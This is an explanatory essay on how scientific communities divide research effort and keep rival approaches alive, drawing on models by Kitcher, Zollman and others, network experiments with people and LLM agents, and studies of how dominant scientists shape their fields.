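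Most scientists choose their own projects, and the wish for credit can spread them across rival approaches. Suppose everyone in the example wants a prize for solving the problem, and each person on the successful approach is equally likely to win it. When all ten work on A, each has a 7% chance of winning. The first person to move to B would have a 15% chance, so people move until seven are on A and three are on B, where anyone who switched would lower their own chances. The group then succeeds 96% of the time, close to the best possible 97%. Kitcher shows that under conditions like these, people who want credit divide roughly in proportion to the approaches' chances of success. They are more likely as a group to solve the problem than people who care only about the truth and all choose the more promising approach.

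The pursuit of credit fails to draw researchers to an approach that needs a minimum number of people. If B needs four, a person who moves there from A alone has no chance of winning, so everyone stays with A. Kitcher suggests that laboratories can help, because a director can move a whole team at once. In the example, a team of four would have a 28.1% chance of containing the winner if it moved to B and a 28.0% chance if it stayed with A. The director would have a slight reason to move the team, although each member would do better by returning to A.

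Strevens (2003) uses a similar argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* to explain the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery only to the first person to make it, even if others were close behind. A second discovery of the same thing usually benefits society little, so there is a reason to reward only the first, even though this looks unfair to the others. A system that rewarded people for talent or effort would give them no reason to leave a crowded approach.

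These arguments assume that people know how likely each approach is to succeed and how many others are working on it. If all ten researchers noticed at the same time that nobody was working on B, they might all switch to it. According to Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, he and Muldoon argue that slightly weakening two of Kitcher's and Strevens's key assumptions changes the results qualitatively.

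Credit can also go to the wrong person. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that each scientist who hears of a discovery credits whoever they think made it first. The economist Thomas Schelling is famous for a checkerboard model of how neighborhoods become segregated, but James Sakoda had published a more general version in the previous issue of the same journal. In Rubin and Schneider's model, well-connected scientists gain credit this way, and the priority rule can move researchers away from the best split among approaches.

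Stubborn people can keep an approach going even when they have no hope of credit. By the 1790s, only a handful of chemists, including Joseph Priestley, still defended the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to show that no force could move a continent. Although Priestley was wrong and du Toit was right, Kitcher thinks both helped their communities by giving an unpopular theory a thorough trial. Stubbornness is an unreliable way to divide labor, though, since nothing makes the number of stubborn people match the number a community needs.

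Funders have more control. A funder who knows that B needs at least four people can pay for four posts at once. The funder still has to judge how quickly each approach runs out of useful work, which the example suggests deserves more attention than the exact odds.

### Followers and mavericks

In Kitcher's example, researchers know what the approaches are and are racing to find a single answer. Much research is more open-ended, and people learn which approaches are good only by trying them. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) represented this kind of research as a landscape. Each of the 10,201 squares on a grid stood for an approach to a topic, and its height stood for the importance of what a scientist would discover there. Most of the grid was flat and worthless, but it had two hills.

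Simulated scientists started on the flat ground and followed one of three rules:

- Controls ignored everyone else. They moved uphill when they could and otherwise occasionally tried a new direction.
- Followers looked at the eight neighboring squares and preferred ones that others had already visited, if those were higher.
- Mavericks preferred squares that nobody had visited, and turned back if the ground got lower.

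Mavericks did far better than followers. Four hundred mavericks explored 90% of the two hills in 200 rounds, while 400 followers explored 17% in 1,000 rounds. Adding ten mavericks to 100 followers raised the share explored from 7% to 15%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks also help followers by leading them to better ground. They recommended having a few mavericks among many followers, because avoiding established methods takes a lot of resources.

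Much of this result came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the code and found that followers would move to a visited square even if it was only as high as their own. A follower alone on flat ground took one step, returned to the square it had just left, and repeated this forever. Controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time.

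With the errors fixed, ten controls always found both peaks, in 107 rounds on average, compared with 6,075 in the original simulations, where they did not always find both. Ten mavericks found both peaks only 75% of the time. Followers also improved, and 100 of them explored 23% of the hills. But mavericks no longer helped them. When Alexander and colleagues added 50 mavericks and counted the two groups' discoveries separately, the followers had explored 21% of the hills. The mixed group explored more than followers alone only because the mavericks explored too.

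Alexander and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "division of labor". People can work on different projects, or they can have different ways of choosing projects. The correction undermines only the argument for the second. Kitcher's prize-seekers, for example, all have the same motive and still spread out. Alexander and colleagues got a similar effect with simulated scientists who all followed the same rule of steering away from anyone working too close to them. A hundred of these scientists typically found both peaks in 37 rounds, compared with 54 for mavericks.

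Johanna Thoma (2015), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, defended mixed groups with a different model. Some of its scientists look for approaches unlike anyone else's, and others for approaches close to existing work that don't repeat it. Mixing the two kinds of scientist helped, provided they could move beyond the approaches nearest to their own and knew enough about what others were doing. Whether a community needs different temperaments, as well as different projects, therefore depends on details that are hard to check in a real field.

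Alexander and colleagues also tried more complicated landscapes, in which the value of one choice depends on several others. Copying other people's successful changes could halve the time needed to find a good solution when similar approaches had similar value, but it made almost no difference when their values were unrelated, because a change that improved one person's approach often didn't suit another's.

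### Passing over the best known solution

Even when copying helps, copying the best solution can be a mistake. Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, simulated groups of 100 people searching about a million solutions, each a list of 20 yes-or-no choices, in a landscape with many separate peaks. Most of the time, people changed one choice at random and kept the change if it helped. Every few rounds, they could also copy someone they were in contact with. In one group, everyone copied the best solution they could see, while in the other, everyone copied a randomly chosen person whose solution was better than their own.

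The group that copied the best solutions was ahead at first, but the other group, which took longer to agree, ended up with better solutions. Suppose people's solutions score 60, 70 and 80, and that small changes can improve the 80 to 85 and the 70 to 95. If everyone copies the 80, the group gets stuck at 85. If the people with 60 copy the 70 or the 80 at random, some will work on the 70 and may find the 95, which everyone can then adopt.

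This takes time, and the advantage was less reliable when people copied one another in every round. Those with the 70 would then often switch to the 80 before they had found the 95. When people copied less often, the group that copied any better solution came out ahead under every combination of settings Wu tried. (How much contact researchers should have with one another is a question in its own right.)

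Under Wu's rule, unlike in Kitcher's example, nobody has to take up an approach they think is worse than their current one. But people can still free-ride. In mixed groups, people who always copied the best solution did better early on, and everyone ended up with the same solution. Wu suggests that funders could always set aside some money for exploratory work, and that communities could make room for people who enjoy trying out odd ideas for their own sake.

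## Keeping alternatives under test for long enough

A community that has spread its researchers over rival approaches, as Kitcher recommended, can still give up the better approach too early. The usual example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1875, two bacteriologists suggested that bacteria caused ulcers, while other researchers blamed stomach acid. In 1954, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people and found no bacteria, but he had used a stain that shows *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of ulcers, poorly. For most of the next three decades, ulcer research focused on acid. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall then discovered *H. pylori* and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

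The philosopher Kevin Zollman thinks Palmer's study was too influential. If fewer people had read or believed it, some researchers might have kept looking for bacteria and found them sooner. On his account, nobody behaved unreasonably, because a large and careful study outweighed the scattered reports against it. One such report came from John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success. He couldn't get his results published and was eventually fined.

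In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) dispute this history. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them among many others. Much earlier, proponents of the bacterial theory had blamed the wrong bacteria, and other researchers couldn't reproduce their results. Surgeons had meanwhile found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion relieved ulcers, and many doctors blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

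The search left out papers in other languages, but four out of 162 is too few for Palmer to have ended a thriving line of research. The ulcer case is still good evidence that a field can neglect a correct theory for decades, but poor evidence that sharing one misleading result too widely caused the neglect. Radomski and colleagues suspect that clear historical examples of this are hard to find, partly because a widely shared result also reaches more critics. An earlier paper that Palmer cited had already warned that this kind of stain was unsuitable.

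### How bad luck can end all testing

The process Zollman describes could happen elsewhere even if it didn't happen with ulcers. Zollman studied it in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, using a model from Bala and Goyal, the economists who described the "royal family".

1. An old treatment works half the time. A new one works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and nobody knows which.
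2. Each scientist starts with some probability that the new treatment is better, and uses it only if that probability is above 50%. The others use the old treatment, which teaches nobody anything about the new one.
3. Scientists see their own results and those of their neighbors in a network, and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. They choose again. If everyone's probability ever drops below 50%, nobody tests the new treatment, so no evidence can arrive to change their minds.

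In Zollman's example, four researchers give the new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better. The last two test it. If it is better and each experiment has a 60% chance of favoring it, there is a 16% chance that both experiments come out against it. If all four researchers see both of those results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, and none of them tests the better treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher saw only one of the results, they would still be at about 56% and would test the treatment again.

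With the same numbers, sharing makes the group more likely to lose the better treatment in the long run. The chance that unfavorable results will ever lead favorable ones by $k$ is $(0.4/0.6)^k$. If all four researchers always share all their results, testing stops when unfavorable results lead by two, which happens 44% of the time. If the two testers never see each other's results, the less confident one gives up at a lead of one (67%) and the more confident one at a lead of two (44%), so both give up only 30% of the time. The group is worse off with sharing even though the less confident tester becomes more likely to stay with the better treatment and the other is no less likely to.

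Zollman compared a ring, where each scientist sees the results of two neighbors, with a complete network, where everyone sees all the results. In simulations with ten scientists, each treating 1,000 patients per round, the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time. Scientists in the ring settled on it in 97% of runs and those in the complete network in 89%, but those in the complete network were much faster.

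These figures cover only cases where the new treatment is better. When the old one is better, every group eventually settles on it, so if the two cases are equally likely, the ring's overall advantage is about four percentage points instead of eight.

The number of links mattered more than how evenly they were spread among people. A wheel, which is a ring plus one person connected to everyone, did worse than the ring but better than the complete network. Zollman also simulated every possible network of up to six people and found that those with more links tended to be less accurate. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in a densely connected group of six as in the most accurate group of that size.

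### Strong opinions and transient diversity

Strong starting opinions can keep a treatment under test even when everyone shares all their results. If the two testers in the example had both started at 95%, unfavorable results would have to outnumber favorable ones by eight before they gave up, which would happen only 4% of the time.

But strong opinions also make skeptics slow to change their minds. Someone who starts at 5% won't try the new treatment until favorable results lead by eight. That takes about 20 rounds for a skeptic who sees both testers' results and about 40 for one who sees only one tester's. A skeptic who sees neither never tries it. Limited contact and strong opinions each keep the better treatment under test, but together they can prevent the group from ever agreeing on it. In Zollman's later simulations of seven people with very strong opinions, the complete network became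 the most accurate, while more of the rings had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement.

### When less contact helps

Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor reran the simulations with a wider range of numbers for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that the ring's advantage soon disappeared as the question got easier. The middle column of the table, calculated from the binomial distribution, shows why.

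| How often the new treatment works | Batches of 1,000 patients in which it works less than half the time | Ring's advantage in accuracy, ten scientists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50.1% | 46% | About 8 points |
| 51% | 25% | Under 2 points |
| 52.5% | 5% | None |

When the new treatment works 50.1% of the time, the results from a batch of 1,000 patients are little better than a coin toss at showing whether it beats the old one, so an early run of bad results is common. At 52.5%, misleading batches are rare, and the scientists' combined evidence quickly outweighs them.

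The ring's advantage over the complete network grew with smaller batches and shrank with bigger groups. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 50.1%, the ring found the better treatment every time and the complete network found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network. Few communities would wait that much longer to avoid an error that happens less than 1% of the time.

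Rosenstock and colleagues point out that recommending less contact is odd, because it helps only when good data are scarce and works by keeping people from seeing the data there are. They would rather have scientists who keep investigating both options, or a rule about how much evidence a field needs before it drops one. In a related model with eight people, seeing everyone's results helped once people explored enough by themselves. A ring network did better than a complete one when people tried the apparently worse option 5% of the time, but the complete network did better at 35%.

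Transient diversity still matters despite these criticisms. Rosenstock and colleagues found that good outcomes depended on it in all the models they discuss. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, found the same pattern in models from economics, biology and the study of organizations. They argue that anything that prolongs transient diversity improves the solution a group settles on but makes the group take longer to reach it.

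The evidence comes mostly from models in which people want the same thing and agree on which of two solutions is better. Researchers with rival theories often disagree about which solution is better, too. The benefits also don't simply add up when, for example, limited contact is combined with strong opinions.

### Choosing a way to keep alternatives alive

Reducing contact between scientists would be hard because they want others to know about their work. It would also be wasteful, since a journal that published more slowly would delay good results along with bad ones. A short separation with a fixed end is much more practical. Before the Event Horizon Telescope project released its image of a black hole, four teams made their own images from the data without consulting one another, and then compared them. This kept one team's errors from spreading to the others and caused only a small delay.

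Stubbornness can keep alternatives under test at no cost to a funder, but it is as unreliable for this as it is for dividing labor. Nobody can make stubborn people stop once the evidence has settled the question.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes, can also keep alternatives under test. In simulations by Gabriel and O'Connor, groups with a moderate bias did better than groups with none, because their members kept testing options that unbiased members would have dropped. With a stronger bias, the groups split into camps that never agreed. These results are a reason to worry less about mild bias, but not to encourage it, because there is no practical way to hold a whole field's bias at a moderate level, and scientists who ignore some of the evidence on one question will probably do so on others.

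Dividing science into separate disciplines lets each one keep its own methods, even if people within it tend to conform. But a better method may then take years to spread from one discipline to another, so the disciplines still need some contact.

Funding a minority approach seems the best choice for most communities, because it doesn't require anyone to be stubborn or to miss useful data. If a funder in the four-researcher example paid one person to test the new treatment whatever the others thought, everyone could see every result, and bad luck could never end the testing. Bringing someone from even odds to 99% confidence in the right answer would take about 60 experiments on average, and the funder could then stop.

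Funding minority approaches raises practical problems. When a field has many funders, they may all back the same favorite unless they tell one another their plans. Laboratories with specialized equipment can't easily switch topics, so a funder may have to support a few of them for a long time instead of moving researchers between topics. People who work on an unpromising approach will probably discover less, and it seems fair to compensate them for the damage to their careers. If experts disagree about which approaches are promising, a funder can reject the clearly bad proposals and choose among the rest at random.

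Medicine has an additional problem, because doctors shouldn't give patients a treatment they believe is worse. While doctors still disagree, a funder can pay each one to test the treatment they prefer. Once nearly all doctors prefer the same treatment, it may be wrong to continue the test even if the evidence would be useful.

Zollman now also stresses that ways of preserving diversity can have serious drawbacks, since they slow agreement and some tend to divide communities into hostile groups.

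### Experiments with people

Laboratory tests of these ideas usually give people a problem with many possible solutions, some much better than others, and let them see what their neighbors in a network have tried. According to Smaldino and colleagues, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) found that fully connected groups did best when there was a single good solution, but that groups with fewer connections did better when there were several tempting but inferior ones.

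Derex and Boyd (2016) had people combine ingredients into potions against a virus. A successful potion could become an ingredient in later ones, so early discoveries determined what a group was likely to find next. None of the fully connected groups escaped the limits of its early choices, while more than half of the partially connected groups did. This is some of the best evidence for keeping groups partly separate, but it concerns inventions that people can combine, and rival theories often can't be combined.

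The experiment by Mason and Watts (2012) went the other way. Groups of sixteen people searched a map for its most valuable spot over fifteen rounds, and everyone saw the choices and scores of three neighbors. The researchers varied how many steps separated people in the network. Groups with shorter paths, where news traveled faster, scored higher, even on maps with many misleading peaks. (Zollman lists this experiment among those in which limiting information sometimes helped, but other accounts agree that faster networks won.)

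An earlier simulation by Lazer and Friedman had predicted the opposite, because its simulated people copied the best solution they could see. Mason and Watts's participants copied only partly and inaccurately, so they kept trying different solutions even when information spread quickly. In another experiment, Shore and colleagues (2015) found that people paid attention to what their neighbors were doing and avoided searching the same places. The scoring may also have mattered, because people earned points in every round, which favored groups that found good solutions quickly.

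In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) reproduced both results in simulations by changing how people copied. Groups in slow networks did better when everyone copied the most successful person they could see, while groups in fast networks did better when people copied the most common solution among their contacts. People who copied the most common solution adopted it only after several others had, and otherwise kept searching by themselves, so the group didn't all follow one early success.

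Whether a community would benefit from less contact therefore depends on how its members respond to each other's results. More contact probably helps if they treat a colleague's success as one more piece of evidence and continue with their own work, but it may not help if they drop that work to join whoever is ahead.

### Recent tests with AI models

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) repeated the map search with groups of sixteen copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. At first, the shape of the network made no significant difference. The copies tended to start at the center of the map, so they had little to learn from one another. When the prompt also told each copy to pick its first location at random, groups with shorter paths did better, as in Mason and Watts's experiment. The added instruction raised scores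 by more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks. Sixteen copies of one model are an extreme case, but people who trained in the same place may also start from similar ideas, and changing who talks to whom won't make those starting ideas more varied.

Disagreement that nobody takes seriously may not help either. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) examined the effects of introducing dissent into groups of older language models. The results for GPT-4o mini matched the theory that dissent helps if it ends when the group agrees, but does harm if it continues regardless. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, dissent helped only when the models revised their beliefs as well as their answers. Similarly, appointing a devil's advocate may change what people say in a meeting without leading anyone to test an alternative.

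Diversity also has to end at some point, and *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) models how this might happen. The simulated scientists compare the phlogiston theory of burning, which predicts that a burnt substance loses mass, with the oxygen theory, which predicts that it gains mass. In one version, the substance gains mass, but only eight of the sixteen scientists measure its mass. The other eight measure how much gas it absorbs, and both theories start with the same prediction for that measurement.

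When the scientists shared only what they thought each theory predicted, those measuring mass favored oxygen and those measuring gas favored phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favor oxygen. The gas group was right to follow the mass group, which had the decisive evidence. If the mass measurements had been misleading, sharing support would presumably have spread the error just as effectively. Sharing support for a theory is therefore safer after several groups have tested it separately.

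### Finding out which kind of problem a community faces

No pattern of contact within a community is best for every question. Grim, Singer and colleagues found in *Question Difficulty, Epistemic Success, and Convergence* that the pattern's effects on accuracy and speed depend on the nature of the question. The questions below can help someone judge whether a community should do more to protect its alternatives.

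1. Does evidence about an approach arrive only if someone works on it? Astronomers with rival theories can all learn from the same eclipse, so a neglected theory can recover without help. A neglected drug can't.
2. How often would a well-run study favor the worse approach? If the answer is close to half the time, no single study should end a line of work. If it is one time in twenty, people can share everything and move on quickly.
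3. How many groups are producing evidence, and how much does each produce? A large field with plenty of data will usually correct an unlucky start, but a field with five small teams may not.
4. Who would still be testing the less popular approach after one more bad result? If nobody can name such a person, it may be worth paying someone to do it.
5. How hard would it be to start again later? Researchers can reopen an old data set in an afternoon, but it may take years to rebuild a laboratory whose staff have left.
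6. What does delay cost, and who pays for it? Ten more years of disagreement about the age of a fossil harms hardly anyone, while ten more years of using the worse treatment harms patients.
7. Do supporters of the rival approaches agree on what would count as success? If they don't, more time may only harden the disagreement, and they should settle on a test before running more studies.

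## Keeping dominant scientists from closing off rival research

A rival approach may also go untested because researchers don't want to compete with an eminent scientist, or can't get funding while that scientist's allies control it. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they change their minds. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time" and call it Planck's principle.

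Studies of famous theories have found little evidence that older scientists take longer to accept them. Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, summarizes two of these studies. In one, age made no difference to whether 78 scientists accepted evolution between 1859 and 1869. In the other, older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones. Age seems to matter more in everyday research. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, which covers nearly all biomedical papers since 1946, reports that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas.

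Eminent scientists could still hold back a field without being slow to change their own minds, if their presence keeps other people out.

### What happened after eminent scientists died

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin started with 12,935 leading life scientists in the United States. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. The timing of a death usually has little to do with whether a field is ready for new ideas, so comparing fields before and after a death is fairly close to an experiment.

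To define the fields, Azoulay and colleagues took the papers from each star's last five years that listed the star as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. They then used an algorithm from the medical database PubMed to find other papers on the same subject. For one paper on how yeast forms spores, it found 72. This produced 3,076 narrow subfields, which they matched with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive. The matched subfields came from papers in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations and a star of similar age. Before the deaths, the number of papers followed much the same trend in both groups.

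After a star died, the number of papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the matched subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Neither figure includes the star's own papers. The co-authors had written about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, though that estimate is imprecise. Both changes grew over the following years, and research grants followed a similar pattern.

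The 8.6% rise is small in absolute terms. People who had never worked with the star published about three papers a year in the average subfield, so the rise amounts to one extra paper per subfield every three or four years, or about two a year across all of a typical star's subfields.

The extra papers were unusually influential. The increase was larger in each higher citation band, and the number of little-cited papers fell slightly. Most of the authors were new to the subfield but had already published elsewhere. They studied the subfield's main questions but drew on more recent work from outside it, and mostly didn't build on the star's papers.

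However, they seldom overturned the field. When new work displaces old work, later papers cite the new work and stop citing the old. Azoulay and colleagues found little of this, and describe the change as many small revolutions that left earlier approaches in place.

### Deterrence and the collaborators left behind

Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a star discouraged outsiders from entering the field. In support of this, the increase came mostly from subfields whose stars were especially accomplished. It seems less likely that the stars had been blocking their rivals directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Leaving these people out hardly changed the results.

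The evidence for deterrence is indirect because it consists largely of ruling out obstruction. The counts of panel members and editors also leave out people who review individual papers, who have some power over rivals without holding an official position. Some outsiders may have stayed away for a good reason, such as expecting the star to reach the interesting results first.

After a star scientist dies, the star's collaborators may continue to keep newcomers out. In the subfields of the most eminent stars, outsiders' papers increased less where researchers often wrote together, cited one another heavily or worked on very similar problems. They also increased less where more of the star's collaborators sat on funding panels or seemed to hold editorial positions, and where collaborators received more of the funding. These differences were all in the same direction, but many were small enough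 to be due to chance. Duede and Evans (2024) therefore overstate the evidence when they write in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that innovation follows a star's death only if the star's former students don't control the top journals and grant panels.

A star's death doesn't necessarily help science as a whole. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their extra papers replaced work they would have done on other subjects. The subfields that grew most were ones where the star's research had been losing momentum, which may not be typical of the star's whole career. The results also don't fit well with the idea that aging scientists hold back new work, because most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. The effect was small and uncertain for older stars.

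Azoulay and colleagues draw no policy conclusions. They point out that a leader who gets a young field to stick to shared methods may help it make progress, and that the hope of leading a field may encourage people to take risks. They also warn against applying the results to fields that depend on very expensive equipment, where the rules for using that equipment will probably favor insiders.

### Whether claims from close-knit groups hold up

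A dominant group can also mislead a field by confirming its own mistakes. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases a human gene's activity. They used data from LINCS L1000, a program in which robots had tested thousands of compounds on cells. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' results went in the same direction. Overall, 55.6% of the claims replicated, compared with 50.3% expected from random matching. Among the 21,181 claims where the robots' results were consistent across experimental conditions, 60.4% replicated.

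Among those consistent claims, the ones with wider support replicated more often. Claims with little support, nearly all of which came from a single paper, replicated 19% more often than chance, compared with 45.5% for claims with about seven supporting papers.

For each of 2,493 claims that several papers supported, Danchev and colleagues then measured how much those papers had in common. They also measured centralization, which is high when a few people are authors of most of the papers and everyone else is an author of only one.

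| Feature of the papers behind a claim | Odds ratio for replication | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More support in the literature | 23.2 | 9.1 to 59.3 |
| Less overlap in authors | 6.3 | 4.1 to 9.8 |
| Less overlap in methods | 6.3 | 3.4 to 11.5 |
| Less overlap in the papers they cite | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| More centralization | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.48 |

Each odds ratio compares the highest value of one feature in the data with the lowest, without adjusting for the other features. Suppose a claim from the least centralized group has a 75% chance of replicating, which is odds of 3 to 1. For the most centralized group, the odds would be 3 × 0.36, or 1.08 to 1, which is a 52% chance. The ratios can't be multiplied because the features overlap. When Danchev and colleagues put all the features into one model, support and centralization accounted for most of the effect of the others.

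Papers that shared authors agreed about a drug's effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers that didn't. If only a centralized group had studied a widely supported claim, the claim was predicted to replicate about as often as one from a single paper.

These results don't prove that centralization makes research less reliable. Andrew Gelman suggests on his statistics blog, in *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, that outside laboratories may prefer to study results that generalize well. If so, true claims would attract independent teams, but the teams' independence would not be why the claims held up.

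Two of the researchers reply in the post. Evans thinks that outside laboratories can't know beforehand which claims are right, and that insiders are more likely to hold back results that contradict their earlier ones. Danchev adds that if close-knit groups were left with the unreliable effects, their papers should often conflict, but they almost never do. But Danchev accepts that the findings are only associations.

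The replies don't fully answer Gelman, because outside teams don't need to know anything beforehand. If they publish when a claim works and drop it when it fails, only the originators' papers will support false claims. The data fit this explanation too. For claims that eventually won wide support, the first paper matched the robots' results 72% of the time, compared with 60% for claims with little support. Under either explanation, someone deciding whether to believe a claim can treat independent support as a good sign, but a funder who wants to know whether breaking up close-knit groups would improve research needs better evidence.

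### How fields narrow

Limited spread of a subfield's ideas can be an early warning of collapse. In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023) followed 28,504 biomedical subfields. They measured each subfield's social spread, meaning how distant the authors who cited it were from the authors they cited, based on who had worked with whom. They counted a subfield as collapsing if its citations dropped exceptionally fast over two years, which happened to 4,480 of them. The odds of collapse were 74% higher for a subfield with social spread one standard deviation below average than for one with spread one standard deviation above (95% interval 44% to 111%). Subfields in which star scientists wrote a larger share of the papers also collapsed more often.

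The main example is Piero Anversa, whose team claimed around 2000 that stem cells could regenerate damaged heart muscle. Anversa also reviewed hundreds of papers for *Circulation Research*, more than anyone else in that period, and served on editorial boards. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the results, and journals eventually retracted more than 30 papers amid allegations of fabricated data. Researchers who had studied heart regeneration more carefully suffered as well. The case shows how much reviewing one person can do, but because it involves alleged fraud, it is a poor guide to how honest leaders affect their fields.

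A collapse in citations doesn't prove that the ideas were wrong, because researchers also leave a field when it has answered its main questions. Funders were slower to leave, and more than 80% of the collapsed subfields received new grants afterwards.

Eminent scientists may also make their followers' work less original. In *Don't follow the leader*, Kelty, Baten and colleagues (2023) identified 303 stars among 292,394 physicists, based on how many highly cited papers each had written. They measured a paper's innovation by counting the pairs of terms in it that had never appeared together. Physicists who often cited stars wrote about more varied topics and received more citations. But when Kelty and colleagues excluded papers written with a star, physicists who cited stars more wrote less innovative papers. Papers by a star's most frequent citers were also 8% more similar to one another than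 papers by occasional citers.

Another comparison by Kelty and colleagues is less convincing. People who began their careers working with stars were later less innovative than people with no connection to stars who had ranked in the most innovative tenth during their first five years. The researchers had chosen the second group for being innovative, so it isn't surprising that its members stayed ahead.

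A successful method can narrow a field even when no one person dominates it. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analyzed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured how unevenly keywords were distributed, on a scale where 0 means all keywords are equally common. The figure had been flat for decades but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

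They also followed researchers who moved between AI, computer systems and theory, and found that 54% of 918,862 moves were into AI. Many researchers would have ended up there even if they had moved at random, because AI's share of all computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% after 2017. But AI gained more people than it lost in every year.

Lu and colleagues argue that each breakthrough reduces the variety that the next one depends on. After each of the two earlier breakthroughs they studied, new terms appeared more often for a while and then less often. They acknowledge that too little time has passed since 2022 to be sure the same is true of large language models. The concentration may also have been worthwhile, since AI research produced new terms at a higher rate than the rest of computer science. As with the ten researchers choosing between two approaches, much depends on how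 soon adding people stops helping.

The history of AI is a good argument for preserving minority approaches. For decades, most of the field worked on programs that followed explicit logical rules, and Duede and Evans say the early successes of those programs drew interest and funding away from neural networks. They add that computers were then too weak, and data too scarce, for neural networks to do well. More funding might therefore not have produced today's systems much sooner, but it mattered that some people kept working on neural networks.

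### The amyloid dispute

The best-known recent accusation that dominant scientists suppressed rival research concerns Alzheimer's disease. According to the amyloid theory, the disease begins when protein fragments called amyloid beta build up in the brain. In 2019, the journalist Sharon Begley reported in the medical news outlet STAT that researchers with other theories blamed powerful supporters of the amyloid theory for decades of rejected papers, refused grants and damaged careers. By then, many drugs aimed at amyloid had failed to help patients.

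In a later trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease, those who took lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid, declined 27% more slowly over 18 months than those who took a placebo. A second antibody, donanemab, also slowed decline. These results are good evidence that amyloid contributes to the disease, as supporters of the theory had argued. But the benefit of lecanemab was only 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and about one in eight patients who took it had swelling in the brain. Most of the decline continued even after treatment had removed much of the amyloid, so the case for studying other causes is still strong.

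The trials don't show whether anyone suppressed rival research. A theory can be partly right and still receive too much of a field's money, and its supporters can treat rivals unfairly even if they are right about the disease. The testimony is also hard to weigh, because most grant applications fail whatever theory they rest on, so even a field with fair reviewers would contain many disappointed people with unpopular ideas. As with ulcers, showing that a field concentrated on one explanation is easier than showing why. Comparing how reviewers treated proposals of similar quality on amyloid and on other theories would provide better evidence.

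### Remedies

The easiest remedy to justify is to pay an unconnected team to test a field's most important claims, preferably with a different method. This is worthwhile even if Gelman's explanation is correct, because the test helps show whether the claim is true. Duede and Evans propose a "competition policy" for science, under which an agency or the funders themselves would make sure that important facts receive independent checks and that important problems attract several approaches. They report no trial of this policy.

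Duede and Evans also explain a drawback of independent checks. Scientists need to understand and trust one another's methods, and they often learn to do so by working closely together. As of 1975, nobody had built one type of laser without help from someone who had built one before. If an unconnected team fails to repeat a result, the claim may be false, or the team may lack a skill that nobody wrote down. The original researchers should therefore be available to explain their methods, but shouldn't run the test or decide whether to publish the results.

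If outsiders mostly stay away from a field because they expect to lose to its leaders, funders could reserve some grants for people who have never worked with those leaders. The outsiders who entered after a star's death produced highly cited work, which is encouraging. But they chose when to enter, often when the star's research was already slowing down, and a grant might attract people with weaker ideas. Grants would also draw researchers away from other subjects, so they make most sense where one group clearly dominates an important question.

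Funders could also limit how many of a leader's collaborators sit on one panel. Evidence from fields whose star scientists had died weakly supports this, but a complete ban would exclude many of the people who understand the subject best. Such limits would do little about deterrence, since hardly any of the stars sat on panels.

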